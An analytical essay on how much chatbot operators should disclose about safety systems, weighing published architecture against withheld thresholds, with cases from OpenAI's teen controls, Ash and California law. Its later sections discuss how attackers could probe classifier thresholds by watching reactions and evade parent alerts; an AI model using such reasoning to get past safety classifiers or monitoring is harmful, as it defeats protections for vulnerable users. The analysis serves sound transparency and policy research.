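# Publishing the architecture of an AI safety system while withholding its thresholds, prompts and routing rules

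## The parts of a deployed safety system and what can be said about each

A public chatbot consists of a language model, which writes the replies, and a safety system, made up of software and staff that watch conversations for signs of danger and intervene when they find them. The company that runs the chatbot, its operator, can describe this safety system in more or less detail. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

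Some operators publish the safety architecture, meaning the parts of the system and the order in which they act, but withhold the tuning values, meaning the settings that determine what those parts do with a given message. For example, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developer documentation for the British government's chatbot, explains how a language model checks each answer against a numbered set of rules, but the file that configures the rules is in a private repository. People disagree about whether this kind of description helps the public oversee a system or mostly helps those who want to get past it.

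The question of what to disclose is especially pressing for chatbots used by teenagers, because the adults who rely on the safety system see almost nothing of it. Nearly 60% of US teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a RAND researcher. In a 2025 survey by the researcher and colleagues, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice, and almost two-thirds of those had told nobody.

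### One message, step by step

Suppose a 15-year-old types "I can't do this anymore" late on a school night. The message could be about chemistry homework or something more serious.

The system first has to decide whether to treat the account as a teenager's. It can rely on the age the user gave or estimate one from how the account behaves. When the estimate is uncertain, the operator has to choose what happens. OpenAI uses the under-18 version of ChatGPT in that case (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025).

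Next, the message goes through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, usually by scoring how strongly it points to something like self-harm, say from 0 to 1. Often two classifiers run in sequence. A small, fast one flags messages that might indicate a risk, and a slower language model checks the flagged messages more closely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for self-harm. The slower model can use a safety prompt, written instructions that define what counts as danger.

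The system then compares the classifier's score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher. If the message scored 0.64 (an invented figure), the system would act with a threshold of 0.5 but let the chat continue with a threshold of 0.8. With the higher threshold, the teenager could not tell a message that scored 0.79 from one that scored 0.05, because the chat would continue after either.

If the score is high enough, a routing rule sends the conversation to another model, a stricter mode or a human reviewer. Ash, a mental health support chatbot, has such a stricter mode. Once its classifiers confirm a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. A routing rule may also use information beyond the single message, such as whether the same account set off the classifier last week.

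The last step is the alert to a parent. According to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a small team of trained reviewers at OpenAI looks at the case before OpenAI notifies the parent. The system's boundaries matter most at this step. These are the stated limits on what the system covers or allows, such as the kinds of danger that can lead to an alert. OpenAI notifies only parents who have linked their account with their child's, so if the 15-year-old's parents never did, they get no alert, whatever the score.

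An operator can publish some details of each of these steps and withhold others. The third column below covers failure behaviour, which is what the system does when a part gives a wrong, late or uncertain result, or is unavailable.

| Step | Architecture and boundaries to publish | Failure behaviour to publish | Tuning values to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age estimate | Signals that feed the estimate | Which version an unclear case gets | Score that separates teenager from adult |
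| Classifier | Kinds of danger, languages, whether it reads one message or the whole chat | Known weak spots, such as very long chats | Text of the safety prompt |
| Threshold | That a threshold exists and who may change it | How often the system errs in each direction | The number itself |
| Routing | Possible destinations | What happens if a destination is down | Conditions that trigger each route |
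| Human review | Who reviews, and at what hours | What happens when the queue outgrows the staff | Rules that move a case up the queue |
| Parent alert | Who receives it, for which dangers, how fast | What happens to a late or undelivered alert | Score or pattern that sets it off |

Some details don't fit neatly into one column of the table. The existence of a stricter mode is architecture and its trigger is a tuning value, but how long the mode lasts could be classed as either. Ash's lasts five turns, a number its makers published. More importantly, error rates depend directly on the threshold, but an operator can publish them while withholding the threshold.

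### What a threshold trades away

A safety system can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. For any given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are real crises, and every flag produces one alert. The operator is choosing between a low threshold and a high one.

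| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real crises caught | 90 | 70 |
| Real crises missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 300 |
| Total alerts | 2,090 | 370 |
| Miss rate | 10 / 100 = 10% | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Share of alerts that are real | 90 / 2,090 = 4.3% | 70 / 370 = 18.9% |

With the low threshold, more than 95 alerts in 100 are false, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless conversations. There are 99,900 harmless conversations, so that 2% produces about 2,000 false alerts. When the danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Accuracy is close to useless as a published figure for the same reason. A system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of these conversations and would miss every crisis.

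Lowering the threshold catches 20 more crises but produces 1,700 more false alarms, or 85 for each extra crisis. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who handles the alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to review (also an invented figure), reviewing them all takes about 174 hours at the low threshold and about 31 hours at the high one.

In practice, such choices also depend on staff time. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. For the September 2025 half of the sample, clinicians checked every conversation that at least one reading had flagged and Ash's own classifier had not. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16%) were real cases. The clinicians could not keep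 up with the volume, so for the December half the team required flags from at least three of the four readings. That left 68 conversations to check, of which 35 (51%) were real cases.

This threshold was the audit's, not the chatbot's, and the two halves of the comparison come from different months, but the figures changed in the same direction as in the invented table. The team also checked for cases the stricter setting might miss. Among 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, clinicians found none in which a person at risk had received no crisis resources. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, by the usual rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

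There is no agreement on whether a classifier should lean toward false alarms or toward misses. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a small model for screening conversations with chatbots, argues for over-flagging because a false alarm only requires a human to look again, while a miss fails the person the screen is meant to protect. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a system that sorts medical chats by urgency, with an emergency detector set to keep false alarms down. The argument for over-flagging seems sound where a reviewer checks alerts before they reach the family. It is weaker if alerts go straight to parents, because each false alarm then exposes a private conversation that was never a crisis.

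*CLARITY* is unusual in publishing its threshold, which is 0.11, but readers can learn little from it about how well the detector works. The detector missed roughly half of the emergencies in its test set, although such a low threshold might suggest that it raises an alert at the slightest sign. The share it missed can be calculated from the published error figures. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, was 0.72. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real emergencies caught), was 0.59. Since F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), recall was 0.59 × 0.72 / (2 × 0.72 − 0.59), or about 0.50. This calculation requires the error figures but not the threshold.

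Changing a threshold also cannot fix a poor classifier. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that when its filters let through content they should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response. Such tuning catches some of the missed content but adds false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a classifier that better separates content that should be blocked from content that should not.

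### Failing open and failing closed

Any part of a safety system can time out, crash, or return output the next part cannot use, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when one does. A system fails open if it carries on as though the check had found nothing. It fails closed if it treats the missing result as a sign of danger and either blocks the reply or hands the conversation to something stricter.

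Microsoft's content filter for AI models hosted on its Azure cloud screens both what users type and what the model writes. Microsoft documents that the filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The software that made the request then receives an error message that filtering did not happen. Unless the developer has written code to respond to that message, the user sees an ordinary answer.

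*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) illustrates failing closed and one of its drawbacks. It describes a checking layer for mental health chatbots in which a language model extracts facts from the conversation and fixed rules act on them. When the layer is uncertain, it blocks by default. After working with clinicians, the team revised the rules and reworded the extraction prompt. On a set of borderline prompts designed to reveal excessive refusals, the rate of blocking outcomes then rose from 6% to 16%. The rule changes explained only a net 6 of the 50 additional blocking outcomes. The new prompt accounted for the rest, largely because it led the model to answer in a form that the layer could not read in 56 cases. The team discussed this drawback with the clinicians, who agreed to keep the default.

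Rewording one prompt, combined with the rule for uncertain cases, more than doubled how often the system blocked. A description of the architecture would have been the same before and after this revision.

A system can fail closed in one part and open in another. If the classifier goes down, a chatbot might switch to its most cautious replies (failing closed) but send no parent alerts until the classifier is back (failing open). The missing alerts are much harder for a parent to notice, because a parent also gets no alerts when nothing is wrong.

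### The dispute over partial disclosure

Outsiders may still be able to learn something about a value that an operator withholds. Anyone with an account can try probing the system, which means sending it inputs and inferring from its reactions how it decides. Researchers and consumer groups can find out how the product performs by running a black-box test, which uses only inputs and visible outputs. An operator can also grant an auditor or regulator confidential access, meaning information or system access that the public doesn't get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what outside evaluators might receive about safeguards, from a list of mechanisms, through error rates and intervention thresholds, up to the classifiers' weights and training data. Each higher level makes gaps easier for evaluators to find but also makes a leak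 more useful to an attacker.

Supporters of partial disclosure say it lets outsiders hold the operator to what it has published. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing design, evaluation methods and governance while sharing filter thresholds only through trusted channels. It cites open-source software, where openness exposed flaws and sped up repairs. The testers behind Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) could measure parent alerts against a one-hour target because OpenAI had stated one. Opponents say a published design helps attackers and doesn't prove that the system works. *The operational security failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens AI security to fraud detection, where methods stop working once they are public, and proposes sharing safety research only with vetted organisations under enforceable secrecy. The complaint about proof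 comes mostly from child-safety advocates, who want more disclosure. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the non-profit Fairplay asks how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, and with how many people. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that companies use in-house, says details of a safeguard can both reassure outsiders and expose its weaknesses.

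## What operators publish, what they withhold and what the law requires

OpenAI's documents for families explain when the company alerts a parent, who looks at the case first and how ChatGPT guesses a user's age. They don't include the number of chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, which Golin asked for. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to publish similar descriptions, but not these figures.

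### Alerts to parents

The most detailed account of the alerts is a help article, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. It lists three grounds on which a parent with a linked account may receive one:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health problem.
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

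Parents can infer from these boundaries much of what will not trigger an alert. Drug use, bullying and sexual exploitation are not on the list. Alerts about eating apply only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse the web, or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI sends an alert about violence only if it closes the account, so a teenager who writes about hurting a classmate but keeps the account would not trigger a violence alert.

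It is harder to tell who reviews a case of violence. OpenAI says the process for deactivated accounts "may differ" but doesn't explain how. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said at the launch of the teen version that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. That may include the violence cases, but a parent can't tell from the help article alone.

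OpenAI also warns in the article that the alerts are not real-time monitoring, may miss some concerns and may not work for up to a few hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The alerts also stop if ChatGPT identifies a linked account as belonging to someone 18 or older, because it then removes the parental controls. OpenAI tells both the parent and the account holder when this happens. If the system has got the age wrong, the parent cannot switch the alerts back on alone. The teenager can verify their age, or the parent may be able to send a new invitation, which the teenager has to accept.

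None of these warnings includes a failure rate, so "may not identify every concern" could describe a system that misses one crisis in a thousand or one that misses half.

OpenAI has given some relevant numbers outside the help article. Jonas gave Engadget the one-hour target for alerts, which the article omits. The article is also vaguer about the delay after linking. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI put this delay at three hours when it responded to Common Sense Media, whose testers had received no alerts from a set of newly created accounts. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts, but not all, were inside the three-hour window. Neither number is a tuning value, and OpenAI gave one to a news site and the other to a critic, so a fear of helping attackers can hardly explain why the page parents read omits them.

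The wording of the boundary has also changed. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI promised to contact parents when reviewers saw "signs of acute distress", whereas the current article refers to a "serious self-harm concern". OpenAI may have changed the standard its reviewers apply, or only the words. Outsiders cannot tell which, because "acute" and "serious" could each describe a wide range of thresholds.

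OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 post that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and said it considered that better than staying silent. We can't tell from this how many real crises lead to an alert, because a case has to pass both the classifier and the reviewers before a parent hears of it. If the classifier flagged 90 of 100 real crises and the reviewers confirmed 80% of those (invented figures), parents would receive alerts about 72. The error rate that matters to a family is therefore the one for both steps combined. An operator could lower its classifier's threshold, announce that it leans toward caution, and still send few alerts because its reviewers apply a strict standard.

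### Age estimates

Everything above depends on ChatGPT treating the account as a teenager's. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the kinds of signal its model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A newer help article, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts, what score separates a teenager from an adult, or how often the model is wrong. It acknowledges in the newer article that the prediction is "not perfect" and can change over time.

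OpenAI explains in detail what happens to adults the model mistakes for teenagers. When an updated prediction moves an adult into the teen version, they get an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. They can prove their age by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days.

There is no equivalent for a teenager whom the model misclassifies as an adult. This is partly unavoidable, since the system can't send a message about an error it hasn't detected. But complaints therefore give a skewed picture of the model's performance, because an adult stuck with teen restrictions has a reason to object, while a 15-year-old with the adult version mostly doesn't, and the parents may never find out. A published error rate would be the main way for the public to learn how common this error is.

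OpenAI applies the teen version when it is "not confident" about someone's age, but it does not publish how confident it must be, so different thresholds would fit the published rule. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 accounts a 10% chance of belonging to a teenager, and such estimates are right on average. About 100 of the accounts then belong to teenagers. If OpenAI treats users as adults when the chance is 10% or lower, those 100 teenagers get the adult version. If the cutoff is 5%, all 1,000 accounts get the teen version, including about 900 that belong to adults.

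Some of the people pressing OpenAI for more information want statistics rather than its settings. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a post for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, and how many families have linked accounts. They also asked how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one when it should. An operator could answer all of these questions with a few totals and rates. OpenAI does publish other statistics about teenagers. Engadget reported that, on the day Common Sense Media released its critical report, the company announced that nearly 1.2 million teens had used ChatGPT's interactive learning visuals in one week, and that fewer than 2% of teen users had spent more than three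 hours in a row using ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it had added evaluations for under-18 users to its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. The evaluations cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content, and the company has promised to keep measuring and publishing what it learns. But OpenAI describes them as tests of how its models perform in challenging cases, so they don't show whether the classifier flags the right conversations. A model can reply very well to a suicidal teenager in a conversation the classifier never flags, and the parents would not be alerted. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, the scores also don't give error rates for everyday use.

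### Prompts and classifier papers from other companies

The International AI Safety Report found that developers vary widely in how much information they share. They also differ in the kind of information they share. Some companies publish material that OpenAI's documents for families leave out, but do not describe an alert system for parents.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and Claude's include guidance on how to respond to people who seem to be in distress. Anthropic has also published research on its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues explained how the company trained classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. They reported that an updated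 version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The work dealt with dangerous scientific knowledge, so the refusal figure can't be carried over to a classifier for self-harm, where harmful and harmless messages look much more alike.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. An unauthorised change to the prompt had just led the chatbot to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, people could look in the public repository and see that xAI had deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Here publication gave outsiders something that a one-off description would not have given them, a dated record of changes they could set beside the chatbot's behaviour. They still had to trust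 xAI that the published prompt was the one in use.

These system prompts shape what a chatbot writes, whereas a safety prompt tells a classifier what counts as danger. A system prompt doesn't determine which conversations go to a reviewer, and Grok's doesn't reveal whether xAI has reviewers for such cases. OpenAI's closest counterpart is its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. As OpenAI describes the section on under-18 users, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

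Publishing its prompts has not earned xAI a reputation for safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade AI companies, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic came first, partly because of what the institute calls relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it used a broader set of evaluations and worked with outside testers. The index grades companies as a whole, so it doesn't show which ones protect teenage users better. But it suggests that reviewers give little weight to a single published component if the rest of a company's safety work is poor.

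### Marking what is missing

Laws on the most powerful AI models go furthest in regulating how a company withholds information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Within 30 days of any material change to it, they must publish the new version and justify the change.

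A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

A requirement to mark what is withheld is modest, and it would change how OpenAI's help article reads. A parent can't currently tell whether OpenAI has measured its miss rate and kept it private or has never measured it. If the company had to mark the gap, it would have to either give a reason for secrecy or admit that it has no figure. OpenAI could say that it withholds the threshold because people could use it to avoid detection, and others could dispute that reason. It would be much harder to give a convincing reason of that kind for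 withholding the number of alerts sent last month.

The redaction rule has a weakness because it covers only information that would otherwise have appeared in the document. SB 53 asks developers to describe how they "approach" a list of topics, and one that does so in general terms has nothing to redact. The list includes thresholds, but these are used to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, not to decide when to act on a message.

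SB 53 doesn't apply to parent alerts. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot's failures with hundreds of suicidal teenagers in separate conversations would fall outside the definition. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what a company claims about catastrophic risk and its framework, not what it tells parents about alerts.

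New York has largely copied California's arrangement. Its legislature repealed and replaced the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers may redact their transparency reports on much the same grounds as in California, but must justify the redactions and keep records. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

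The EU's rules on publication are looser. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, has a chapter on models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They may leave out material that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and they do not have to mark these omissions in the summary.

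OpenAI meets the American and European requirements with a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May 2026. The framework uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements. The legal duty to publish therefore applies mostly to the dangers that a family is least likely to encounter through a chatbot.

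### California's laws on companion chatbots

Two other California laws deal directly with conversations about suicide. *CA SB243*, passed in 2025, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish "details" of it online. The law defines companion chatbots broadly, as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

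The law doesn't specify how much detail an operator must publish. An operator could publish either two sentences about showing a crisis line or a full account with error rates, and argue that it had complied. The protocol concerns what the chatbot produces for the user, so an operator can describe it fully without mentioning parents.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from the reports on its website, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) notes in its summary of existing law. The reports must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services. This comes close to what Golin asked for, but a count of referrals is hard to interpret. In the earlier invented example, if every flag produced a referral, the low threshold would lead to 2,090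 referrals and the high one to 370, and nearly all of the difference would be false alarms. The count would also grow if the chatbot had more users. To interpret it, readers would need the number of conversations and an estimate of how many referrals were warranted.

The newer law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, was enacted on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). It keeps SB 243's duty to publish the protocol and adds duties for chatbots that children may use, most of which apply from 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to publish a child safety policy and keep it accurate. The policy must explain how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm and how it responds when it detects harm. It must also cover the method for identifying likely children, the default settings and the crisis protocol.

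The law requires a "high-level description" of each. An operator can comply by describing the safety architecture without publishing any tuning values, so California has in effect made partial disclosure the legal standard for children's chatbots. The policy doesn't have to include error rates either. Operators will have to summarise their evaluation results in a risk assessment, which they must document but need not publish. The public will get a high-level summary of an independent audit within 90 days of the operator receiving the report. For existing chatbots, the first audit isn't due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. For at least the first year and a half, then, parents may have little more than the operator's own description.

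An earlier draft set a deadline that outsiders could have checked by timing alerts on a test account. The June 2026 version, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required operators to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law drops the deadline. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent "as soon as practicable", provided this wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line, or do both. An operator can therefore comply at that stage without alerting parents.

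There were reasons to avoid a rigid deadline, since some children are in danger from their parents and a reviewer under time pressure may make worse decisions. Those concerns could justify exceptions or more time without removing the numerical deadline. The draft would also have let outsiders read other people's reports of incidents involving a chatbot. Under the final law, they can submit a report to the operator but have no right to see anyone else's.

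Under the final wording, the duty to act begins when "the operator determines" that a threat exists, and the operator makes that determination with its own classifier, threshold and reviewers. A higher threshold will produce fewer determinations, so the law will require the operator to act less often. Because the published policy does not have to include the threshold or the miss rate, a system that catches most threats and one that misses many could have nearly identical policies.

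New York has passed its own law on chatbots and minors, which takes effect in June 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it restricts chatbot behaviour such as emotionally manipulative replies and encouragement of suicide or disordered eating.

### Error rates in the Digital Services Act

The closest thing to a general duty to publish error rates is in the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online services that carry or store what their users provide. Under Article 15, these services must report at least once a year on how they moderate content, with exemptions for small companies. Services that use automated tools must describe the tools, their precise purposes, indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and any safeguards applied. The article does not require services to publish thresholds, so European lawmakers evidently thought a service could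 disclose its filters' error rates while keeping their settings private.

Legislators designed the act for social networks, marketplaces and similar services, and it is doubtful how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Even where it applies, the figure a company chooses to report can mislead. In the invented example, accuracy is about 98.0% with the low threshold and 99.7% with the high one, so an operator that reported only accuracy would look better with the setting that misses three times as many crises. A law meant to inform parents would have to require operators to report misses and false alarms separately and to explain how they found the cases their systems had missed.

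The table lists what operators publish alongside what the law requires them to tell the public. The duties to publish a policy start in January 2027 under the RAISE Act and in July 2027 under SB 1119.

| Part of the system | Who publishes it | What the law demands in public |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimate | OpenAI: kinds of signal and the default for unclear cases, but no weights, cut-off or error rates | SB 1119: high-level description of the method and what follows from it |
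| Dangers covered | OpenAI: three grounds for a parent alert | SB 1119: high-level description of how the chatbot prevents and responds to harm |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic and xAI: system prompts; OpenAI: principles for under-18 users | No duty to publish the prompts |
| Classifier | Anthropic: research papers, mainly on dangerous scientific knowledge; OpenAI: general design | SB 243: "details" of the suicide-prevention protocol, with no set level of detail |
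| Threshold | The researchers behind *CLARITY*: 0.11; OpenAI: no figure in its documents for families | No duty to publish the number |
| Routing | Ash's makers: a stricter mode of up to five turns | SB 1119: at most a high-level description within the crisis protocol |
| Human review | OpenAI: reviewers check self-harm and eating concerns first | No duty to publish staffing, hours or review times |
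| Parent alert | OpenAI: channels, contents and a delay after linking; one-hour target given to the press | SB 1119: high-level description of the crisis protocol, with no fixed deadline for alerts |
| Behaviour during an outage | Microsoft: its filter lets requests through | No specific duty |
| Error rates | OpenAI: under-18 tests of its models, but no rates for alerts | Digital Services Act: accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, where the act applies |
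| Redactions | Developers covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Description or justification of what they removed, for documents on catastrophic risk only |

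## What a published architecture gives to an attacker

Anyone, including people who want to get past the safety system, will be able to read the descriptions that California will require from July 2027. An attacker may be a skilled adult trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, or a 15-year-old who doesn't want a parent to receive an alert. Cryptographers and computer-security researchers have long argued about whether publishing a design helps attackers more than defenders.

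### Secrets that are easy to keep and easy to change

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, which armies used to send secret messages by telegraph. One, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Another is that users must be able to change the key, the small secret that unlocks the messages, whenever they like. An army can't invent a new cipher every time the enemy captures a manual, but it can quickly choose a new key.

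Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "open design" (the security specialist Adam Shostack reprints the passage in *Friday Star Wars*). They wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough for their purposes. A parent deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT's alerts is one such user.

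Under the principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows the design, but they don't have to publish it. If an operator objects that publishing its architecture would make the system easy to get past, the system was already weak by this standard.

Partial disclosure resembles Kerckhoffs's arrangement, with the architecture as the known cipher and the tuning values as the key, but a threshold is much easier to guess than an encryption key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. A threshold with two decimal places has about 100 possible values, and the system's reaction to a message can show which side of the threshold the message fell on, so an attacker may be able to narrow down the threshold quickly by probing.

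An operator also can't change a threshold as freely as an encryption key, because moving a threshold can change how many crises the system misses. In the invented example of 100 real crises, moving from the low threshold to the high one meant missing 20 more.

Kerckhoffs also required a cipher to be practically unbreakable, and text classifiers fall far short of that standard. The emergency detector in *CLARITY* missed about half of the emergencies in its test set, even though nobody was trying to fool it. This gives operators a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, noted that in some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. Publishing a flaw would then have helped attackers without suggesting a repair, so hiding it could be rational. The same may be true of a classifier's weaknesses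 if the operator knows about them but has no better classifier to switch to.

### Pits and cameras

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how they affect attackers and defenders. Swire wanted to reconcile the computer experts' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity" with the military's long-standing warning that "loose lips sink ships". In his model, a disclosure helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and helps defenders if it teaches them how to fix a weakness or alerts more of them to it.

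| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: both sides gain, so tell selected defenders |

Swire judges how useful secrecy is by asking whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and tell others what they learned. His main example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but everyone who hears about it will walk around it. Secrecy about a hidden camera lasts longer because a trespasser can pass it many times without noticing.

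A chatbot's safety system includes both visible and hidden responses. If it refuses a request or shows a banner with crisis resources, the user sees this immediately and can try something else. But if a classifier flags a teenager's message and the system alerts a parent, the teenager may see nothing and may not find out until the worried parent speaks to them.

Each attempt on a public chatbot takes little effort, and users collectively send it millions of messages. Swire's example of repeated attack, US military computers attacked more than 10,000 times a month, is small by comparison. The security researcher Dave Aitel had objected to Swire that anyone can run a program as often as an attack requires. Swire's answer, which Aitel quoted in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), was that an attacker may not have continuous access to software running on someone else's system. This applies to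 chatbots, because an operator can limit messages, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, although a determined person can usually open another one.

How much an attacker learns from testing the system depends on which part they test. Someone who gets a visible reaction every five seconds could collect about 17,000 results in a day. Someone who tests parent alerts one message at a time, and waits an hour after each because that is OpenAI's target for sending an alert, would get 24. Human reviewers would also see the flagged attempts. If no alert arrives, the tester can't tell whether the classifier missed the message, a reviewer dismissed it or the alert is late. The settings behind alerts are therefore likely to stay secret longer than the settings behind refusals.

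This partly supports the LessWrong post that compared AI security to fraud detection, since fraud detection also works by watching people who can't see the monitoring. Swire thought surveillance methods should generally stay confidential, even where firewalls and packaged software should be open. He added that there might be reasons besides security to be open about surveillance, such as checking that the people doing it obey the law. Families also have a reason besides security to want openness, because a teenager should be able to find out that a stranger may read their messages and contact their parents.

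Attackers can easily share what they learn. Swire learned from his sons how quickly video game players shared secrets and cheats online, and teenagers can swap tips about a chatbot in the same way. But in interviews with network security experts, he also found that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following someone else's script and couldn't work out what to do when a step failed. A teenager with a second-hand tip probably wouldn't know what to do either if the tip stopped working after the operator updated its classifier.

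Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to put a defence in place. Microsoft's email program Outlook was an example, because millions of users had to install each security fix themselves. A chatbot runs on its operator's servers, so the operator can change a threshold for everybody at once without announcing it.

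Parents, however, are the kind of defenders Swire had in mind. Millions of them act separately, and an operator has no practical way to tell them how the alerts work without their children finding out too. Parents who learn that drug use doesn't trigger an alert can watch for it in other ways, but they can't use the fact that the threshold is 0.64.

Swire's model therefore supports publishing boundaries and failure behaviour because parents can act on them, even though some teenagers will use them to avoid alerts. It gives much weaker support for publishing thresholds. The list of grounds for an alert belongs in the "information sharing" cell, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. Such information is usually shared only with selected defenders, but that isn't possible when the defenders are the general public.

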